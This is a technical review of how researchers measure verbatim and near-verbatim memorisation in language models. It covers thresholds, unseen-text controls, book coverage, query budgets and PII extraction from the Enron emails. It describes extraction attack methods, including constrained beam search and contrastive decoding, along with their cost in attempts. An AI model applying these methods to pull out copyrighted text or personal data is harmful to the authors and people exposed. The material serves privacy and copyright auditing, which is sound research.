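### How long a passage must be

Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, before they count it as memorisation, though no sharp change occurs at that length. In the suffix-length experiment, the gap between the greedy match rates for training and unseen text was widest, at roughly 10 percentage points, when suffixes were about three tokens long. But the model also reproduced about 22% of the unseen suffixes of that length. When the threshold was set so that 0.1% of unseen passages exceeded it,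 the share of training passages that exceeded it rose from about 0.5% with one-token suffixes to 2.7% with 50-token suffixes.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, shows the risk of a much lower minimum match length in a critique of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which reported recovering up to 85–90% of the words of some copyrighted books from commercial models. The study's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on other books, then gave each model a detailed summary of an excerpt, typically 300 to 500 words long, and asked for the full text in the author's style. They did this 100 times per excerpt and counted every run of five or more words that appeared anywhere in the book.

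Cooper objects that a phrase such as "two cups on the table" can easily occur by chance, especially in output about a hundred times as long as the book. The summaries also supply names, events and some of the original wording. The researchers discarded matching runs of five words that were already in the prompt, but this does not rule out matches that a model builds from the summary's details. If a summary mentions Frodo, a companion called Sam and a walk down to the marsh, a capable model may write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorised the book.

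Some of the study's results support the objection. In 24 of its 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories instead of real books and described the result as near-zero extraction, yet coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was 19.4%.

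The models may still have memorised the books. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction. Short matches, taken together, could also be good evidence if the researchers ran the whole procedure, including the fine-tuning and the summaries, on books published after the models were trained and reported their coverage. Without that comparison, a reader cannot tell how much of the 85–90% is memorisation.

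Length is a proxy for unpredictability, but a long sequence such as the numbers from 1 to 100 can be easy to predict, and a phone number is hard to guess despite being short. A 50-token minimum is a sensible default for prose, but it would exclude many of the secrets that matter most for privacy, which need separate tests.

### The dispute over unseen text

Even a long match may be poor evidence of memorisation if models can complete text they never saw. The experiment most often cited for this is by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then collected the sequences for which each model, given 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly. Their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, completed about 150,000 sequences.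 They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete up to 40% of them.

To find the reason, Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for text similar to a random selection of these sequences. In every case they found near-duplicates that differed just enough to escape the filter. When they used a much stricter filter, deleting any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the share that the new model could complete fell to about 1%. Those remaining sequences were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had arrived at the text creatively.

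*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-deletion experiment with OLMo 2 1B. Many of the sequences the model had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate. These tend to circulate in slightly different versions, so deleting one version leaves others behind.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues deliberately made models complete new text. They took three recent texts of about 250 tokens, including part of a *New York Times* article, and made as many as 2,000 corrupted copies of each. In some copies they replaced half the tokens with random ones, and in others they randomly switched letters between upper and lower case. After fine-tuning on the corrupted copies, many of the models could reproduce the original almost perfectly, although no long run of its tokens had appeared in the fine-tuning data. Larger models generally did better.

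Cooper and colleagues reply that these models had effectively seen the text. They count a passage as part of the training data if the data contain anything within a stated edit distance of it, so by their definition a model that completes a passage after training on near-duplicates has memorised it. This accounts for most of the 40%, and Liu and colleagues' own search supports it. Liu and colleagues argue only that searching for exact runs of tokens is a poor way to decide whether a text was in the training data, though others use their conclusion to claim more. For developers, this means that deleting a document from the training set does not guarantee that the model cannot reproduce it.

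The model can, however, predict the patterns that survived the strictest filter without having memorised them. A sequence of Roman numerals could score close to 1 and pass almost any threshold, so the conformal test would wrongly call it memorised. The false-positive rate allows for such errors. If one unseen passage in a thousand is this predictable, the controls will reflect that frequency, and the calibrated rate will subtract it.

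*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) compares extraction rates for deduplicated training text and 10,000 unseen samples. The two rates became almost identical as the training set grew, and the paper concludes that all successful extraction from a sufficiently large, deduplicated dataset is due to generalisation. This result seems harder to reconcile with treating extraction as evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues object that the unseen samples may have included near-duplicates of training text, which would raise the rate for unseen text and hide some memorisation.

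Even if the result is correct, it doesn't undermine the matched comparison, because the researchers used one. They ran the same test on seen and unseen text, found no difference and rightly attributed nothing to memorisation. The OLMo 2 experiment used a different model, different data and longer suffixes, and showed a clear difference. Whether a match is evidence of memorisation depends on the test and the text, so a developer has to make the comparison for its own model.

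### What the test assumes and what it misses

The guarantee depends on the controls being absent from the training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out that this is often hard to establish, even for researchers who know that a particular passage was in the training data. A recent date is not enough to establish it, since new articles quote old ones. In the Wikipedia experiment, Cooper and colleagues eventually found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. Ten were at the top of the ranking, where they raised the threshold. Removing all 12 increased the calibrated rate for 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate, about 0.02%. Contaminated controls make the test too cautious, and in this case the test missed most of the memorisation.

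If the controls are instead harder to predict than the training passages, the threshold will be too low and too many passages will count as memorised. This would probably happen if an evaluator tested boilerplate code against controls from novels. Sometimes no good match exists. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so an evaluator would have to use other unseen mysteries and say so. A single book, even by a living author, needs a different approach, like the one used for *The Da Vinci Code*, because there is no population of passages to sample.

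Developers can build better controls than outsiders can. Before training, a developer can set aside a random sample of documents from each source and discard any of these that have near-duplicates in the rest of the data. These controls come from the same period and sources as the training text. An outsider who relies on dates has to compare older text with newer text, which may cover different subjects.

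The false-positive rate also applies to each passage separately. This is fine for estimating an overall rate, but less suitable for listing passages and claiming that the model was trained on every one. Suppose an outsider tests 5,000 passages that may or may not have been in the training data and wants at most a 5% chance of making even one false claim. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the 5,000 passages, so each test could have a false-positive rate of at most 1 in 100,000, and the outsider would need about 100,000 controls.

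However, adding controls cannot limit how much memorised text the test misses, so the calibrated rate is a lower estimate of how much the model has memorised.

Researchers generally accept missed cases to avoid false claims, which makes sense when the result may support an accusation of copying. A developer deciding whether to release a model has more reason to worry about missed cases and may prefer a looser threshold. For OLMo 2 32B, raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 10% increases the calibrated rate from 3.70% to 23.22%. But the additional passages all have generation probabilities below the stricter threshold, so an attacker would need very many attempts to obtain most of them.

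## Near-verbatim copies and whole works

An evaluator has to decide how close a copy must be to count, and over what unit to add the copies up. Depending on these choices, two evaluators can recover the same text from a model and report very different amounts of memorisation. One may reject a passage because of a single altered comma while the other accepts it, and one may average over random passages while the other works through a single book.

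### How many changes to allow

Suppose the training data contain the sentence "The ferry leaves the harbour at six every morning", and an evaluator prompts with "The ferry leaves". If each word is one token, three possible outputs score as follows:

| Output | Edit distance | Exact match required | One edit allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the harbour at six every morning | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| the harbour at six each morning | 1 | Fail | Pass |
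| the harbour at nine each morning | 2 | Fail | Fail |

The second output differs from the original by one word. An evaluator who requires an exact match would count it as a failure and give it the same score as unrelated text.

The tolerance is the largest edit distance at which an output still counts as a copy. A tolerance of zero requires an exact match, while Google's definition of an approximate match allows up to five edits in 50 tokens.

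Edit distance ignores meaning. It counts one edit for replacing "every" with "each", which barely changes a sentence, and one edit for replacing "six" with "nine", which gives the wrong departure time for a ferry. Allowing a few edits suits prose but works badly for phone numbers and passwords, which are useless to an attacker if one character is wrong.

A difference in formatting can make an exact match fail. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 2 70B had less than a 0.1% chance of reproducing exactly but a 77.7% chance of reproducing as a near-copy. The near-copy differed from the original by as little as a space after a dash.

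### Why near-copies are hard to count

With greedy decoding, a tolerance is cheap to apply because there is only one output to compare with the original. With sampling, the model could produce many different near-copies, and the evaluator needs the chance of getting any of them. This near-verbatim probability is a sum:

near-verbatim probability = sum of P(v | prompt) over every text v within the tolerance

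For another *Gatsby* passage, Llama 1 13B has a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text. It has a 14.8% chance of producing one near-copy, which is also the greedy output, and a 6.7% chance of producing another. The chances of these three outputs alone add up to 35.8%, two and a half times the chance of the exact text.

The evaluator can compute the probability of an exact copy by running the model over the passage once, but computing the total probability of all near-copies would mean doing this for each one. For a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 1.6 million texts with at most one substituted token and 1.25 trillion with at most two. With up to five substitutions there are about 7 × 10²⁸, before counting insertions and deletions. Nearly all of these are nonsense that the model is very unlikely to write, but the evaluator does not know in advance which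 ones are likely enough to affect the total.

An alternative is to sample from the model and count the near-copies. If a passage's near-verbatim probability is 0.1%, the evaluator needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one near-copy, and around 100,000 for a reliable estimate. Taking 100,000 samples for each of 10,000 passages would require a billion outputs.

### Searching for the likely ones

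Decoding-constrained beam search avoids most of this work by looking only for the most probable continuations. Ordinary beam search builds several continuations in parallel and repeatedly drops the least probable. The constrained version considers only tokens that the chosen decoding method could produce, so the probabilities it yields are those a user of that method would face. With top-k sampling and k = 40, it works like this:

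1. Give the model the prefix, keep the 40 most probable next tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.
2. Keep the 20 most probable of the resulting continuations.
3. Extend each of the 20 with its own 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates. Multiply each candidate's probability by that of its new token.
4. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and repeat step 3 until they are 50 tokens long. After the last token, keep all 800.
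5. Discard every candidate that is more than five edits from the true suffix, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

The Leeds example shows why a search that keeps several continuations finds text that greedy decoding misses. After "The meeting is at noon", greedy decoding picks "on" and misses the passage. A search that keeps two continuations would retain both "noon on", with a probability of 0.40, and "noon in", with 0.32, and would then reach "noon in Leeds".

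The sum of the candidates' probabilities is a lower bound on the near-verbatim probability. Each candidate is a different text whose probability is computed exactly, so the sum cannot exceed the true probability, but it omits any near-copies that the search dropped.

For memorised text, the search should discard little that matters. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% must average at least about 87% per token. At most nine of its tokens can differ from the model's most likely choice, because each such token has a probability of at most 50%, and ten would bring the total below 0.1%. The continuation therefore stays close to the most likely path, where the search is concentrated. The bound is less reliable when the probability is spread thinly over many near-copies.

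The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. In a check on one *Gatsby* passage with a near-verbatim probability of about 1%, the bound came to 89.4% of an estimate based on 10,000 samples. Drawing only 20 samples would usually have produced no near-verbatim copy of the passage. A variant drops any candidate that already has too many errors to finish within the tolerance, which leaves room for others and lets the search stop early when no candidates remain.

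### What exact matching misses

The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. They counted a passage as extracted if greedy decoding reproduced it, or if its probability under top-k sampling was at least 0.1%:

| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most inclusive test found four times as many passages as the standard one. The researchers ran the same tests on 5,000 unseen Wikipedia passages, where the rates stayed close to zero even with five edits allowed.

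With sampling, allowing five edits raised the OLMo 2 count by about 80%. For Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*, it raised the count by 46% in the 7B model and 59% in the 70B model. Because the increase varies, no fixed correction can convert an exact-match rate into a near-verbatim rate.

In the 70B model, 1,606 passages passed only because of the tolerance. The model could not have reproduced 1,289 of them exactly, because at some point the true token was not among the 40 it could choose from. Yet the average near-verbatim probability of the 1,606 was 8.6%, so an attacker could expect to get a near-copy of a typical one in about a dozen attempts. The changes were mostly to spelling, punctuation and minor syntax. The researchers suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel, in which case some apparent errors could be accurate copies of a different edition.

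### Passages the model nearly knows

Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, also look beyond exact matches, by counting how often the model's top-ranked token is wrong. They feed the model the true passage and check, at each position in the suffix, whether it ranks the true token first. If it fails at k of n positions, they call the passage a k/n-correction.

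This measure differs from the edit distance of the output. The Pythia passage from which greedy decoding diverged at the 37th token would score only 1/50, however much the rest of the output differed from the original. A passage can therefore fail even a greedy test that allows some errors, although an attacker would need to correct only one token to recover it.

Chen and Shokri tested 7,000 training passages from seven kinds of text, using the last 10 tokens of each as the suffix. Pythia 6.9B ranked every suffix token correctly for 10.5% of the passages and missed one or two tokens for another 18.7%. Code was the most exposed, with more than 40% of the GitHub suffixes completely correct.

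They then tried to recover the passages with misses by comparing the model with a much smaller one, Pythia 70M, which has presumably memorised less. At each step, their method takes the model's 20 most probable tokens and chooses the one with the highest score:

score = 2 × P(target model) ÷ (1.5 × P(small model) + 0.5)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the target model gives a common word a probability of 0.5 and the true word 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.6 and 0.05. Greedy decoding picks the common word. The method scores the common word at about 0.71 and the true word at about 1.39, so it picks the true word, whose probability under the target model is far higher than general knowledge of English would justify.

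On average across the seven kinds of text, this method recovered 9.1% of the passages with one miss and 0.2% of those with two. It also failed to recover about 13% of the passages that greedy decoding gets right, so an evaluator should run both methods.

Chen and Shokri describe all the remaining 89.5% of passages as partially memorised. That is too broad, because a passage qualifies even if the model gets all ten tokens wrong. They also did not count misses on unseen text. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the predictability of the text could account for about a quarter of exact 10-token matches, and it probably explains a larger share of passages with one or two misses. The result is evidence that some passages just outside the exact-match count are recoverable, but it is weaker evidence that most training text is partly memorised.

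### Measuring a whole book

The measurements so far apply to single passages, but an author or publisher wants to know how much of a particular work a model can reproduce. To measure this, Cooper and colleagues slide a window along the entire text. They take 100 tokens from the start of the book, use the first 50 as the prefix and calculate the probability that the model generates the next 50. Then they move forward 10 characters and repeat. *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, yields about 27,000 windows.

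The windows overlap heavily because outsiders rarely know how a developer divided a book for training. A passage that is hard to extract from one starting point may be easy from another a few words away, so closely spaced windows are likely to include an easy one.

Coverage is the share of the book that lies in at least one suffix whose probability reaches a chosen threshold, τ:

coverage(τ) = characters inside at least one suffix with probability ≥ τ ÷ characters in the whole book

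Suppose a text has 1,000 characters, and three suffixes pass, covering characters 100 to 300, 150 to 350 and 700 to 900. The first two overlap and together cover 250 characters, and the third adds 200, so coverage is 45%. Adding the three lengths would count the overlap twice and give 60%.

Each character lies in roughly 20 suffixes and counts as covered if any one of them passes. Coverage is therefore a generous measure, and it depends heavily on the threshold. The study gives these figures for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books:

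| Threshold | *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter*, Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.89% | 25.48% | 0.40% | 0.38% |
| 10% | 75.44% | 15.00% | 0.10% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 43.26% | 4.40% | 0.08% | 0.12% |

At the study's main threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* is 96.3%. This does not mean that someone could extract 96.3% of the book in one go, because the test supplies the 50 true tokens before each suffix. Anyone using this method to copy a book would already need at least half of the text.

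Prefix length also matters. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rises from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. An evaluator who used only the standard length would conclude that the model had memorised little of the novel. But parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates, stayed below the threshold at every length tested.

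### Two hundred books, fourteen models

Cooper and colleagues applied this procedure to 14 models, using 200 of the nearly 200,000 books in Books3. They drew 100 at random and chose the other 100 by hand, including works by authors suing Meta, popular titles and obscure ones. The models included Llama and Pythia models, which were trained on Books3, and Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books. Others came from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google, and it is not known whether these were trained on Books3. The experiments took 394 days of processor time.

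Most books had coverage below 2%, even in Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B, though many exceeded 10%. The researchers extracted almost nothing from the play *M. Butterfly*, for example, except the copyright notice, whichever model they used. But Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books more or less completely, including *Harry Potter*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Ulysses*. Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised George Orwell's *1984*.

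The extreme cases were often famous books, which tend to appear repeatedly online in quotations and pirated copies. But the model mattered as much as the book. *The Alchemist*, from the random half of the sample, had coverage of 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B. Size cannot explain this roughly tenfold gap, because the models are similarly large. Newer Llama models also tended to memorise more of a given book than older ones of similar size, so a developer cannot assume that a result for its previous model holds for the next.

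The researchers chose half of the 200 books by hand, so the distribution of coverage across them does not describe Books3 as a whole. To estimate memorisation across the collection, they tested random passages from it and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of them.

Like the averages that developers publish, this one can hide nearly complete copies of some books, which would give their authors reason to object. If all the books in Books3 were the same length, the model could reach 0.6% by memorising 0.6% of every book, or by memorising all of 1,200 books and none of the other 198,800.

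The researchers also checked that their method did not find memorisation where there was none. In Phi 4, the passages from *We Were Eight Years in Power* that passed were famous quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible, which the model had probably seen elsewhere. They then tested Llama models on four books from 2025, after the models' training had ended. In one, a novel, only the copyright notice and popular quotations scored as high as 10⁻¹⁵, a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold. The 0.1% threshold is therefore so strict that coverage based on it leaves out a good deal of memorised text.

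### A threshold for each book

In later work, Cooper and colleagues replaced the 0.1% threshold with one calibrated for each book. They paired four books from Llama 3.1's training data, including *The Da Vinci Code*, with newer, unseen books by the same authors. In two of the pairs, both books came from the same series and shared characters and plot elements. They scored every window in both books of each pair and used the highest score in the newer book as the threshold for the older one.

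The researchers first removed quotations of earlier works from the newer books, because these would have set the thresholds too high. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the newer book in the *Hunger Games* pair, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", which was certainly in Llama's training data. The researchers removed only quotations whose earlier source they could verify on the web, then rounded the highest remaining score up to the next power of ten.

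For Llama 3.1 70B, the resulting thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. The lowest is equivalent to about 29% per token, against 87% for the 0.1% threshold. Coverage at these thresholds was high for three of the four books:

| Book in the training data | Coverage at its own threshold | Coverage at a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
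| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, had only one window above its threshold of 10⁻²⁴. It was in the training data like the others, so the method does not find memorisation in every book the model was trained on.

Unlike the conformal test, this procedure has no known false-positive rate, because each threshold comes from the highest score in one unseen book. Another book by the same author might contain a more predictable sentence, which would raise the threshold. The last column of the table suggests that this would not change the conclusion, because the model would still have memorised more than half of *The Da Vinci Code* even if the true threshold were 100,000 times higher. This figure does not measure how much of the memorised text an attacker could obtain in a realistic number of attempts.

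The researchers also used beam search to calculate near-verbatim coverage of *The Da Vinci Code*, allowing five edits. At the book's own threshold, coverage was 51.5%, lower than the 68.5% for exact copies, even though every exact copy is also a near-copy. The figure is lower because beam search gives only a lower bound, and at such tiny probabilities it drops many continuations that the exact calculation includes. Evaluators who want to find everything a model has memorised should run both calculations and count a passage if it passes either.

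### Scoring a long output

Coverage describes what a model could produce in short pieces, given the right prefix each time. Cooper and colleagues gave a more direct demonstration by having Llama 3.1 70B write out *Harry Potter*. Starting from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", the model generated 50 tokens at a time with beam search, using up to 3,000 tokens of its own output as context. When it stopped at the end of a chapter, they inserted the next chapter heading. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting, although the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

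Few long outputs are this faithful. Over tens of thousands of words, an exact match is hopeless, and a model may skip a scene, add one of its own or drift away from the book and return. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, devised near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, to score such outputs, including those they obtained from commercial products. It compares the output with the book as follows:

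1. Split both texts into words and find the longest run of words they share. Repeat the search in the text before and after that run, until no matches remain.
2. Join neighbouring runs if at most two unmatched words separate them in each text, and the two gaps differ by no more than one word.
3. Discard any run with fewer than 20 matched words.
4. Join neighbouring runs again, now allowing gaps of up to 10 words that differ by no more than three.
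5. Discard any run with fewer than 100 matched words.
6. Add up the matched words that remain and divide by the number of words in the book.

nv-recall = matched words in the remaining runs ÷ words in the book

Suppose a model is reproducing a 1,000-word story. It gets 60 words right, changes one, gets the next 70 right, replaces the following 30 with its own and then gets 80 right. The first two runs are joined into one of 130 matched words, since the changed word does not count. The gap of 30 words is too long to bridge, so the last run is counted separately and falls short of the 100-word minimum. The nv-recall is 130 ÷ 1,000, or 13%, even though the output contains 210 words of the story.

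Nv-recall is deliberately strict. Its 100-word minimum excludes the short phrases that inflated the results in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, where five matching words were enough to count. It also counts each part of the book only once, however often the model repeats it, and can miss passages that appear in the wrong order. A low score may therefore understate how much the model reproduced.

Nv-recall and coverage measure different things, so their percentages are not comparable. Coverage comes from the model's probabilities, with true text from the book supplied before every passage tested. Ahmed and colleagues calculated nv-recall from text that the model generated after they gave it only a short opening. A book can have high coverage and an nv-recall of zero if the model refuses to continue or diverges from the book's text on the first page.

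Because nv-recall is a share of the whole book, it can make a substantial copy look small. For a novel of 100,000 words, an nv-recall of 1% means 1,000 copied words, possibly in one unbroken passage. Evaluators should report the number of copied words and the length of the longest unbroken passage as well as the percentage.

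## How the number of attempts changes the measured risk

The generation probability of a passage is the chance that the model produces it in one attempt, but attackers can usually try many times. A passage with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing will probably not appear in a single attempt, but it almost certainly will in 10,000. An evaluator therefore needs a query budget, which is the number of attempts the attacker can make, to judge whether a generation probability is high or low.

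### From one attempt to many

Researchers now account for the number of attempts with a measure introduced by Hayes and colleagues. A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if an attacker who prompts the model with the passage's prefix n times has a probability of p or higher of getting the exact suffix at least once. The greedy prefix test is the special case in which n and p are both 1.

The link between n and p comes from the chance of failing every time. If p_z is the generation probability of the passage, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p_z, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is 1 minus that, so it reaches p when

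(1 − p_z)ⁿ = 1 − p, which gives n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − p_z)

The Pythia passage that greedy decoding missed has a generation probability of 16.2%. An attacker needs 17 attempts for a 95% chance of extracting it, since log(0.05) ÷ log(0.838) is 16.95. Extracting it takes about six attempts on average, but an attacker who stops after six has a 65% chance of extracting it.

When the probability p_z of generating a passage in one attempt is small, log(1 − p_z) is almost exactly −p_z, so a 95% chance of generating the passage at least once takes about 3/p_z attempts. A passage with a p_z of 10⁻⁵ therefore needs about 300,000 attempts.

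The choice of p matters less than the choice of n. For any passage with a low generation probability, raising p from 50% to 99% takes only 6.6 times as many attempts, whereas realistic values of n range from one to many millions. In the email test by Luo and colleagues, raising p to 99% reduced the number of addresses extracted from the left-to-right model from 213 to 139.

The formula assumes that the attacker repeats one prompt with the same sampling settings. If the attempts differ, with success probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). One good prompt can then replace many poor ones. For example, one attempt with a 1% chance is about as likely to succeed as 1,000 attempts with a chance of 10⁻⁵ each.

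### Why one scoring pass is enough

A single scoring pass gives p_z exactly, and the formula then gives the chance of extraction for any number of attempts. If p_z is 10⁻⁵, an evaluator estimating it by sampling would need about 300,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage even once. When scoring, the software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which avoids rounding errors with very small numbers.

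An evaluator who keeps the model's raw scores from one pass can move the boundary between prefix and suffix, or recalculate the probability for a different temperature or k, without running the model again. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which presents a toolkit for privacy audits, uses this method.

Hayes and colleagues tested the shortcut formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 outputs for each with Pythia 6.9B, and the results matched its predictions. The probability takes more work to estimate for diffusion models, because they can fill in the blanks in many different orders and each order gives a different probability. Luo and colleagues averaged over 1,024 patterns of hidden tokens per passage, and their estimates agreed closely with 100,000 actual generations.

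### Results on the Enron emails

Hayes and colleagues tried the measure on older models, GPT-Neo 1.3B (2021) and the Pythia family (2023). They used 10,000 Enron emails from the training data, with 50-token prefixes and suffixes. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails from Pythia 2.8B. With top-k sampling (k = 40) and enough attempts, the rate rose to 9.04%, nearly seven times as high. For Pythia 12B, it rose from 3.07% to 16.07%.

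These maximum rates depend on the decoding method as well as the model. Top-k sampling can never produce a passage if one of its tokens falls outside the k most probable at that point, and this ruled out about 9,000 of the 10,000 emails for Pythia 2.8B. Plain sampling gives every passage some chance of appearing, so the extraction rate would eventually reach 100%, though only with an impractically large number of attempts.

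Greedy decoding overstated how much an attacker would recover in one or two attempts and greatly understated how much they would recover in thousands. To match the greedy rate of 1.3% on Pythia 2.8B, an attacker using top-k sampling needed about 17 attempts per email at p = 50%, or about 169 at p = 99.9%. Both figures correspond to a generation probability of about 4%, so the greedy rate equalled the share of emails that sampling would produce, on average, at least once every 25 attempts.

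The most effective sampling setting also depends on the number of attempts. With a single attempt and p = 10%, sampling from the top two tokens extracted about 1.5% of the emails, more than sampling from the top 40. As the number of attempts grew, sampling from the top 40 came to extract more, because it can produce passages that sampling from the top two excludes.

Greedy decoding also ranked two models in the wrong order. It extracted more from Pythia 1B (0.76%) than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but with sampling GPT-Neo leaked more at every budget. This can happen if one model has more passages like the Pythia example, which sampling extracts easily but greedy decoding misses. A developer choosing between the two on the greedy result would have picked GPT-Neo, which leaks more to an attacker who samples repeatedly.

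Allowing more attempts also lowers the generation probability needed to count as extraction, so predictable text can start to qualify. Hayes and colleagues compared training emails with unseen ones. At p = 10%, the extraction rate for unseen emails was effectively zero up to 50,000 attempts, where the threshold is a generation probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Even with many more attempts, it stayed below 1%, compared with over 5% for the training emails.

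### Memorised, and within reach

In their 2026 work on matched comparisons, Cooper and colleagues build the budget into the definition of extractable memorisation. A passage must meet two conditions:

1. Its score is above the threshold set by comparable unseen text, so there is evidence that the model memorised it.
2. An attacker is nearly certain to obtain it within a realistic budget, by sampling or by another method of similar cost.

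For example, to have a 95% chance of extracting a 50-token sequence at least once in 100,000 attempts, the probability of generating it on each attempt must be at least 3 × 10⁻⁵, or about 81% per token.

Either the memorisation threshold or the number of attempts can be the stricter limit. In the Wikipedia test of OLMo 2 32B, the threshold for 50-token suffixes was 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The model has memorised a passage just above that threshold, but extracting it would take about 340,000 attempts, more than the attacker has. For 10-token suffixes, the threshold was 0.95. An attacker could easily obtain many suffixes that score lower, but those would not count as memorised.

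For *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, the gap between what the model has memorised and what an attacker could obtain is wide. The figures are shares of the whole book:

| | Verbatim | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 68.5% | 51.5% |
| Obtainable within 100,000 attempts per passage | 12.3% | 18.7% |
| In the 800 continuations from one beam search per passage | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| In the top continuation of that search | 6.1% | 13.6% |

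The 51.5% is a lower bound.

The last two rows show that counting random attempts can make extraction look harder than it is. Using about as much compute as 20 samples, a beam search recovered nearly as much of the book as 100,000 random attempts would. Some of the near-verbatim text it found, covering 2.3% of the book, would have taken more than 100,000 random attempts to extract. An attacker needs the model's next-token probabilities to run the search. Anyone with the weights can compute them, and some hosted services return the most probable tokens with their probabilities.

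The budget of 100,000 attempts also covers only one passage. A novel of 150,000 tokens has 3,000 consecutive passages of 50 tokens, so spending the full budget on each would take 300 million attempts. In their earlier study of books, Cooper and colleagues suggest that the practical risk may be limited if reproducing a work even once takes thousands of prompts.

### What an attacker can afford

Hayes and colleagues recommend no particular n or p, because a risk that is tolerable for a stock phrase may be intolerable for personal data. They suggest estimating how many attempts an attacker could make and ensuring that extraction would take more attempts than that. For a commercial model, the provider's prices and limits are a starting point for the estimate.

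Claude Skills Guide's *Claude Batch Processing Limits (2026)* (2026), a third-party page, lists Claude Opus 4.7 batch prices at $2.50 per million input tokens and $12.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token output costs $0.00075, and 100,000 attempts cost $75. If the model continues the text it receives, which a chat model may not do, this cost will not deter anyone who wants a particular secret.

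Providers also cap spending. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers. At the same assumed price, the lowest cap allows about 670,000 attempts a month and the highest about 270 million. A customer who used all of these attempts on one passage would have a 95% chance of extracting it if the model's probability of generating it on each attempt were about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ on the lowest tier, or 10⁻⁸ on the highest.

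A test that limits the number of attempts per passage can miss a large total risk when the attacker has many targets. Suppose a model has memorised the phone numbers of 10,000 people, each with a 10⁻⁵ probability of being generated in a single attempt, and an attacker makes 1,000 attempts at each. Each person faces a risk of only about 1%, so a test with n = 1,000 and p = 95% would classify none of the numbers as extractable, but on average the attacker would extract about 100 of them. If the attacker would be satisfied with anyone's data, the evaluator should add up the chances of success over all the targets as well as counting the passages that meet the test's threshold.

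### What the attacker knows

To see how the risk changes when the attacker lacks the exact words before a passage, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024), in *PII-Scope*, tried to recover email addresses from GPT-J 6B, an older open model trained on the Enron emails. Many addresses in the usual test set share a domain, such as the same employer's, which makes them easier to guess. The researchers therefore kept only one person per domain and set aside 64 people whose details the attacker might already have. They compared the best result from one attempt with the share of addresses that appeared at least once in several hundred:

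| What the attacker has | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The person's name | 3.9% | 14.0% (256 attempts) |
| The name, and other people's names and addresses | 8.1% | 23.4% (440 attempts) |
| The name, and text from other people's emails | 8.8% | 26.0% (256 attempts) |

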